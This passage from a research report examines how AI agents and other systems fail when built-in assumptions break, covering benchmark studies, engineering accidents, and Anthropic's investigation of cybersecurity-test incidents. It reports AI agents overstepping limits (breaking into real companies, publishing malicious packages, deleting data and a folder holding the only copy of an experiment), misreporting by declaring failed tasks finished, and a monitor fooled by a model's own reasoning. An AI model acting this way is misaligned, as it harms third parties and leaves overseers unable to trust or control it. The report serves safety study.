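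More encouragingly, GPT-5.5's score of 74.5 per cent in the table means that it found a way around the change in about three quarters of its attempts. AGNI kept a change only if the old solution failed, so an agent that carried on exactly as before should score close to zero. Successful runs that never touched the changed part of the system were also rare.

Singh and colleagues also varied how much some models reasoned before each action, which is the kind of test step 2 needs. Moving GPT-5.4-mini from high to low effort saves computation, but its success rate fell by 9 points on ordinary tasks, from 94.5 to 85.4 per cent, and by 20 points on changed tasks, from 61.9 to 41.5 per cent. An operator who tested low effort only on ordinary tasks would miss more than half of the drop on changed tasks. GPT-OSS-120B showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Kimi-2.6 did slightly better on changed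 tasks at low effort than at high effort, so the result supports step 2 for only some models.

On Endless Terminals, telling agents about the change recovered an average of 72 per cent of the gap, with individual models ranging from 59 to 82 per cent, so most of the loss comes from agents not knowing about the change. For these tasks, a sentence in the instructions can serve as a closure report, and it takes very little effort to write if somebody already knows what changed.

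### Noticing a change and finding its cause

Agents often noticed that something was wrong. A judge built on GPT-5.5 read each run on the changed Endless Terminals tasks and recorded whether the agent noticed something unexpected, identified the cause and found a working alternative. GPT-5.5 noticed something unexpected in 80.6 per cent of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 per cent of runs and found a working alternative in 77.5 per cent. Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3 and 47.1 per cent, so in about a quarter of its runs it noticed a problem without identifying the cause.

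Finding the cause of a problem before changing approach seems to matter. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64 per cent of the time when it changed its approach after a diagnosis, and 20 per cent of the time when it did so without one. Weaker models also repeated failed commands more often. Grok-4.20 repeated them in 41 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 10 per cent.

The most useful figure for step 3 is how often an agent declared the task finished immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked. GPT-5.5 did this in 14 per cent of runs and Mistral-Large-3 in 31 per cent. Evidence of the problem was on the agent's screen, but a user who saw only the final message might never learn of it. In many of the other failures, the agent ran out of turns or visibly got stuck, so the adaptation gap does not measure quiet failure.

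### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues tested whether training could close the gap by using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each version was trained on 8,000 tasks, and for some versions half of these were changed tasks from AGNI. The table shows the results on new tasks from Endless Terminals. The last column divides the score on changed tasks by the score on ordinary ones, which shows how much of the model's ordinary success remains after a change.

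| Training | Ordinary (%) | Changed (%) | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38% |
| Half changed tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49% |
| Half changed tasks, each paired with its ordinary version | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49% |
| Paired tasks, plus naming the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59% |

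Training on ordinary tasks raised the model's success rates on the original and changed tasks in the same proportion. The share of success that survived a change stayed at 20 per cent. The adaptation gap widened from 29 to 46 points because the model succeeded more often on the original tasks, so the wider gap does not show that such training makes a model narrower.

Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks and left success on ordinary tasks about the same. This counts against step 1, because the model became more general without training on more tasks or getting worse at the original ones. The extra computation went into making the changed tasks. Each change that AGNI kept required at least eight more attempts by GPT-5.5, a much larger model, and AGNI also used computation on changes it rejected.

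Predicting the terminal's output helped even though that version contained no changed tasks. Learning how the environment responds apparently helped the model cope when the environment changed, which fits the theorems of Richens and Everitt. This prediction requires little extra data, since the agent sees the output anyway.

A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, also gained: when half its training tasks were changed, it succeeded on 35.5 per cent of changed tasks instead of 24.6. But the small model's gains barely carried over to TB-Lite, where its success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding good habits, such as checking the result after the agent made its last change. The agents adopted the habits, but their success on changed tasks hardly rose, and one of the rewards lowered it.

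### What the gap leaves out

The adaptation gap doesn't measure how often a system would fail in ordinary use, because AGNI discards changes that don't matter. Suppose a town makes 100 changes to its streets in a year, and only five affect a planner's usual routes. A planner that copes with none of those five would have an adaptation gap of 100 points in a test built like AGNI, although the other 95 changes did it no harm. To estimate failures in ordinary use, we would need to know how often harmful changes occur, which AGNI doesn't measure.

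The average gap partly reflects the deliberate mix of difficulty levels in the evaluation sets. GPT-5.5 found the assumptions, built the changes, filtered them and judged the runs. It probably has an advantage in the table, because AGNI dropped every changed task that GPT-5.5 could not solve in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 also rated 72 per cent of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how likely they were to occur in practice. The agents had at most 32 turns and faced one change at a time, so the results may not hold for longer tasks or several changes at once.

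*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a different problem, in which an agent has to discover a hidden rule for choosing among four actions. The agent can try out cases of its own and sees how well its choices score. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, GPT-6 Sol scored 62 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 67. Leaving out the rule change raised scores by 6 points on average but hardly affected GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol's main difficulty was therefore discovering the rule, rather than adapting when it changed.

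The agent was worse at describing what had changed. Wang and colleagues compared its descriptions of the rule before and after the change, and the differences scored only 48 out of 100 for overlap with the real changes. An agent can evidently adjust to a change without being able to report it accurately. This agent also had a steady supply of scores to learn from, whereas the planner's server records a success for every route it delivers.

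### Random faults and reworded requests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report more reassuring results on changed environments. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer service tasks. In some runs, tools failed at random with a probability of 20 per cent. In others, the tools used different names and data formats. They measured robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored near 1 for both kinds of change.

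These results are compatible with AGNI's. Renaming a field rarely disrupts a language model's work, and a tool that fails usually returns an error that serves as a warning. AGNI's tests are meant to find the exceptions. Together, the two studies suggest that current agents cope with most arbitrary changes but succeed much less often when a change affects something their method depends on.

Many models were, oddly, more sensitive to the wording of the request than to technical faults. Rewriting an instruction without changing its meaning noticeably lowered some models' accuracy. Results also varied when the same task was repeated. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that solves a task in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36 on it, and all the models had low outcome consistency.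 A single failure after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change caused it, so AGNI's repeated attempts are necessary.

After each task, the agents also rated their confidence that they had succeeded. Calibration has improved a lot in recent models, as it has on single questions. But to warn of a failure, the ratings have to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, which can be measured by how often a successful run gets higher confidence than a failed one. This measure has generally improved on the customer service tasks, but not noticeably on web research, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. The confidence ratings of these models may roughly match their overall success rate without showing which runs failed.

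Some of the apparent overconfidence came from faulty test tasks. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer service tasks, so a model could be confident and correct but still be marked wrong. Calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks.

### When agents notice their own mistakes

Long tasks give an agent more time to notice a mistake, but also to build on it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs of agents working on software, computer use and biology. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging each decision by what the agent knew at the time. Among runs with a mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5 per cent and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5 per cent. When it did acknowledge the mistake, an error message had usually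 prompted it. Agents caught a mistake without any visible sign of failure in only about one run in seven.

These figures come close to measuring the quantity in step 3, but they include mistakes of every kind. Some were false assumptions about the environment, such as expecting a tool that wasn't installed. The most common kind was choosing a strategy that could not work.

Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent if its last step looks correct, and 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs were silent by this definition. This figure probably overstates the problem. Only decisions that change something can count as mistakes under the definition, so a run that ended with the agent reading a file would be silent even if the agent had told the user it was stuck.

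Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76 per cent of cases but solved 72 per cent of their tasks, while computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent. They attribute this to the feedback each environment provides. Software comes with tests that fail when the code is wrong and pass when a repair works, whereas a computer-use agent may detect a problem but have no way to confirm a fix. The tasks also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. If it explains even part, developers can make failures easier to notice by improving the environment, without changing the model.

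Catching a mistake early matters a lot because mistakes come in clusters. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40 per cent after a wrong one. But large language models were poor at finding the first wrong step in a run. The best of the six tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, located it exactly in 27 per cent of software runs and 32 per cent of computer-use runs.

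Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on the annotators' labels, located first mistakes more accurately than those much larger models. When it chose among several of the same agent's attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. This is good evidence that a monitor can need much less compute than the system it checks, although the agent still has to make several attempts at each task.

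Checking only whether the task succeeded can miss serious harm. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The build then finished, and the grader recorded a success because it didn't check for the folder.

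## Investigated failures of deployed systems

Tests can expose a false assumption, but they rarely show why a system's builders made it. Investigators of real accidents can sometimes find out, because they can read design documents and question engineers. The important question for step 2 is whether the builders relied on the assumption to save resources, and for step 3, how long the failure went unnoticed.

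### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence and broke up. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the accident to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that large early in the flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit. The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit had done the same a fraction of a second earlier.

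Engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because the project had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the unit's computer. They left the other three unprotected, including the one for horizontal velocity, because they thought these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data.

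This supports step 2 fairly directly, but saving computation cannot be the whole explanation. The calculation that failed was useful only before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old requirement that an interrupted countdown could be restarted quickly. Earlier Ariane rockets had needed that ability once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 didn't need it. Switching the calculation off at lift-off would have prevented the accident and reduced the computer's workload. The inquiry presumed that the project had kept the calculation because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

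A ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem. Nobody ran one, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project had also planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, using the cheaper of two methods, but dropped the plan in 1992. The recorded reasons were technical, such as that the test signals were not precise enough and that engineers considered the units fully tested already.

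The false assumption therefore survived years of reviews, and the rocket broke up about two seconds after the failure began. During those two seconds the unit sent out diagnostic data, but the main computer treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The data was no use as an alarm because the program that received it could not interpret it.

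The shutdown rule also depended on an assumption. Its designers had random hardware faults in mind, and a backup unit protects well against those, but not against a design error in software that both units run.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's data, shortened here.

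| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
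| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her that way consistently. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement from which to predict her path.

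When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Unlike the Ariane accident, this one didn't follow a change in the environment. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company knew about this behaviour and used motorised dummies to train operators for it, but its software made little allowance for it.

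Uber relied on the operator to make up for such gaps. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB identified her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also pointed out that people monitor automated systems very poorly, and do worse when failures are rare.

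The investigators gave no cost-based reason for how the software handled pedestrians, but they did give one for the weaker monitoring. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, but for technical reasons. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

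So efficiency pressure contributed to the crash mostly by removing an alarm, which is more relevant to step 3 than to step 2. Fixing the assumption apparently didn't take long either. Within about six months, Uber had software that allowed for midblock crossings and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was an easy test, since the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it had also cut its top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and gone back to two operators.

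### Writing the assumptions down

Self-driving companies describe the conditions their cars are built for in an "operational design domain". The US Department of Transportation introduced the idea in a 2016 policy, in which it asked companies to specify the road types, area, speed range and environmental conditions. In Tempe, Uber let its cars drive themselves at up to 45 miles per hour on mapped routes, by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow.

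The software enforced the geographical limit, but operators had to enforce the weather limits themselves. An operator could switch the system on only on a mapped route, and it sounded a warning before the car left the mapped area. If the operator didn't take over, it sounded another and slowed the car down. This is a good way to handle a narrow assumption, because the system checks whether the assumption holds and alerts the operator when it doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues note that even a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope".

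But the Tempe crash happened inside the domain. The road was dry, lit and mapped, and the car had been travelling at just under 45 miles per hour. Place, speed and weather are easy to list and fairly easy to measure, but the behaviour of other people is hard to list or measure. A domain also describes where a company intends its system to work and doesn't guarantee that the system can handle everything that happens there.

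A more complete description might still have helped. If Uber had had to write "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks", any reviewer would have objected that people also cross elsewhere. Lions and colleagues similarly argued that makers of critical equipment should have to declare the limits their design choices impose, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such descriptions and declarations help only with limits that somebody has noticed.

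Somebody also has to read the developer's description of the conditions its system is designed for. At the time of the Tempe report, US regulators asked developers for a safety report covering these conditions, called the operational design domain, and 11 other topics. Submitting one was voluntary, and the regulators didn't publish any evaluation of the reports. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test automated vehicles in California alone.

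### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions across the city, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and the company said the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited where they were.

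The arrangement depended on few cars needing help at once. That assumption is reasonable when traffic lights fail one by one, but a citywide power cut makes them fail together, much as Ariane 5's two units did. If staff could answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrived, for example, the queue would grow by 20 cars every minute.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and would now adapt them to its larger fleet. It didn't say that cost had limited the number of staff. Keeping enough people on duty for a citywide emergency would be expensive on ordinary days, so efficiency pressure may have played a part, but that is a guess.

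This was a loud failure, because anybody in the street could see that the cars had stopped. For a single car, stopping and asking for help is usually much better than driving on with false confidence, but it becomes a problem when many cars do it at once.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

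Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays in the study involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent). It missed these cases even though it sent alerts for 18 per cent of all stays.

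University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said this trained the model to predict the cases doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them.

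A model can do well on that task by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. The original model even used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers in a later study suspected some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicions. An alert based on those suspicions arrives too late to be much help.

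Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 results. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition of sepsis. This makes the failure especially hard to detect. An engineer who compared the model's scores with billing records would have found good agreement, because the check would have relied on the same assumption as the model.

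The published studies don't report whether Epic used billing codes to save money. It seems likely that convenience mattered, because the codes were already in the records and paying doctors to review thousands of charts would have been slow and expensive. This is an inference from the outcome rather than a documented decision.

The failure went largely unnoticed for about three years, and healthcare organisations kept using the model after it was discovered. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that more than 100 were still using the original version in August 2025. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to a new version, which Epic released in 2022.

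The original version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version trains on local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The middle column below gives the threshold score for alerts at which a hospital would catch 60 per cent of cases.

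| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original version did worse at every site, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. This fits step 1, since a model tuned to each hospital beat one built for all of them. But the evidence is weak because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy of the new version to compare it with.

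The thresholds show how a hospital could introduce a new narrow assumption. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and the only visible effect would be fewer alerts, which overworked nurses might well consider an improvement. Hospitals can avoid this by testing the model on their own patients, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so.

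The new version also works less well where patients are more seriously ill, as the original did. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several other conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs for the original from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital could not have relied on any single figure to predict how well it would work there.

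### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It needed to predict what each home would sell for months later. On 2 November 2021 it announced it was closing the programme. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow lost about $304 million in the third quarter, after paying more for homes than it later expected to sell them for.

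The market had changed quickly. Fortune (2021) cited Bank of America figures on sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range where Zillow seemed to be most active. In May 2021, sales were 48 per cent higher than a year earlier, but that growth later fell to about 3 per cent. These are sales figures, so they show a cooling market but don't directly measure Zillow's errors in predicting prices.

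The forecasting's share of the blame is disputed, partly because Zillow's explanation changed. In October, when it stopped signing new contracts, the company blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Two weeks later, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in a Zillow Group statement (2021) that prices were far more unpredictable than the company had anticipated. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company also thought the business would need too much capital.

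These explanations are compatible. When builders are scarce, homes take longer to renovate, so the company has to predict prices further ahead. A forecast that is good enough for a sale in three months may be useless for a sale in eight months. Barton also said in the statement that expanding the programme would make the company's earnings too volatile. That could be true even if its forecasts were as good as anyone's, because a firm that owns thousands of homes loses a lot when prices across the market fall below its predictions.

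None of this shows that Zillow chose a narrow model because a more general one was too expensive, and nobody has shown that a better model was available at all. The case is more useful for step 3, because it illustrates how long some errors take to detect. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032, so for every sale that tested an old forecast, it made about three purchases based on forecasts that nobody could check yet. Even so, the losses appeared in the accounts within months, while the sepsis model's errors took much longer to detect.

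### How much weight case reports can bear

We know about all these cases because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often narrow assumptions cause failures. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected variable, and on that rocket the engineers' reasoning was correct. Boards of inquiry don't investigate successful launches to find out which shortcuts were harmless. Lions and colleagues remark that the project's reviews had successfully dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures. We would need to know about those problems, and about shortcuts that never caused trouble, to judge whether efficiency pressure usually leads to bad assumptions.

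Case reports can also make quiet failures look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 systems fail, half of them quietly, and investigators find 90 per cent of the loud failures but 10 per cent of the quiet ones. They will have 45 loud cases and 5 quiet ones, and might conclude that only a tenth of failures are quiet.

Even careful studies can miss quiet failures. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the model missed a case and doctors never recognized or treated it, the study would not count it as a failure of either.

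After an accident, it's hard to establish that engineers left something out to save resources, because almost any omission saves something and a mistake can easily be described as a saving. The Ariane engineers' workload limit is an unusually specific reason, but investigators learned of it from what people told them afterwards, and found no direct justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. Much stronger evidence would be a document from before the failure showing that somebody estimated the resources needed to handle a condition and decided not to handle it for that reason.

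Hindsight can also make generality look easier than it is. Once investigators had found the faults, the Ariane team could switch off one calculation and Uber could add one goal for pedestrians. Before the accidents, the engineers didn't know which of their many assumptions would matter. The Ariane inquiry told the project to identify every implicit assumption in its flight software about the values its equipment supplied. That is far more work than fixing the one assumption that failed, and it's probably a better measure of the work generality would have required.

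## Incidents in which models were told a live network was a simulation

Investigators can go back to any point in a language-model agent's record, change one sentence and see what the agent does next, which they could not do with the first Ariane 5 launch. Anthropic used this method after discovering that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests in 2026.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. In fact a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about it. The instructions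 also set no limits on where to look. Four incidents followed:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched the surrounding network and broke into a real company's system.
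- Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In the worst run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it broke into a third party's machine.

"There is no internet access" is a stated assumption, and nobody checked whether it was true.

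The models had plenty of evidence that the network was not a simulation. Mythos 5 met bot protection on the repository's registration page and remarked that this looked like the real internet. It also reasoned that publishing the package there would then be a real attack, and unacceptable. One action later it decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the systems' clocks showed 2026. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

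### How the incidents came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents within a day or so. By 30 July it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

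The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed the incident because it left out a set of runs. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

These were mostly quiet failures. The earliest went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found the others only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The repository's security systems did detect the package and removed it in under an hour, but the removal didn't lead Anthropic to the test that had produced it.

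### From false belief to biased reasoning

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. On this reading, the models believed their instructions, "arguably reasonably", and treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the network is live.

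A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness, though it still described the misleading set-up as a contributing factor. The full assessment in September concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

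In the first experiment behind this change, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning after only 1 per cent of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72 per cent and ignored the question after the rest.

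Some difference is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read that there was no internet access. But enough evidence can outweigh that statement. Suppose the statement justified odds of 1,000 to one in favour of a simulation, and each output was twice as likely if the internet was real as if it was simulated. If the outputs were independent, ten would bring the odds to about even, and 20 would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely as a simulation. The outputs were not independent, since a good replica would get many details right at once. Still, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never ran a systematic test of whether the internet was real.

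The second experiment is stronger evidence against the July reading. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If the attack had depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

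When an output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's belief that the network was simulated had some effect on what it did, but it needed far more evidence to abandon that belief than to keep it.

Earlier actions also made the model harder to stop. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

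Questions about the model's beliefs gave less consistent results. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of its answers, but the share fell to about 15 per cent within 200 actions. Later, it acknowledged them twice as often when Anthropic described the question as a private note. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed some signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic regards as weak evidence.

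Unlike some of the agents in the AGNI tests, Mythos 5 identified the right explanation early, but its later reasoning led it to reject that explanation.

### Three models and two assumptions

Anthropic studied three of the four incidents in depth, and the models differed in what they assumed and in what stopped them.

| Model | Assumption in its reasoning | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
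| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | An explicit statement that the host was live, or a very recent reminder of the task's scope |
| Internal research model | The internet is a sealed replica | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real, or permission to end the task |
| Opus 4.7 | The target is real but belongs to the exercise | A clear statement that access was prohibited |

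Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that it had permission, not that the company was simulated. When Anthropic asked, the model said that the company was real in 89 per cent of answers and that it was authorised to access the system in 75 per cent. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made no real difference to its behaviour. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the share to zero.

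The internal research model had looked like the success in July because it recognised a real company and stopped without prompting. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have had a 57 per cent chance of continuing for 100 more actions, though Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent.

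This model at least spent a long time investigating whether the internet was real. It labelled 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while fresh copies of the model labelled 66 per cent of the same observations that way. When Anthropic added an instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay soon after its target disappeared. A lot of the trouble may therefore have come from giving the model an impossible task and no way to end it.

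### Replications and a monitor that was fooled

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 per cent and 33 per cent of runs.

These rates are hard to interpret. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. In every harmful run, the model also said that at least part of its surroundings was fake, which was true in this case. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, but a model that is better at spotting a test may look safer than it is.

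The most worrying result for step 3 is that a monitor reading the transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. As with the Epic sepsis model and its billing records, the check shared the mistake of the system it was checking, in this case because the monitor read the model's own explanation.

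Such failures can still be detected. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour. Its standard safeguards would also have blocked the three main attacks, but testers switch those off to measure what a model can do.

### The UK case, where internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but without the misconfiguration. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the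 worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. It called its targets "personas".

AISI detected the incident through unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. This kind of detection doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its actions.

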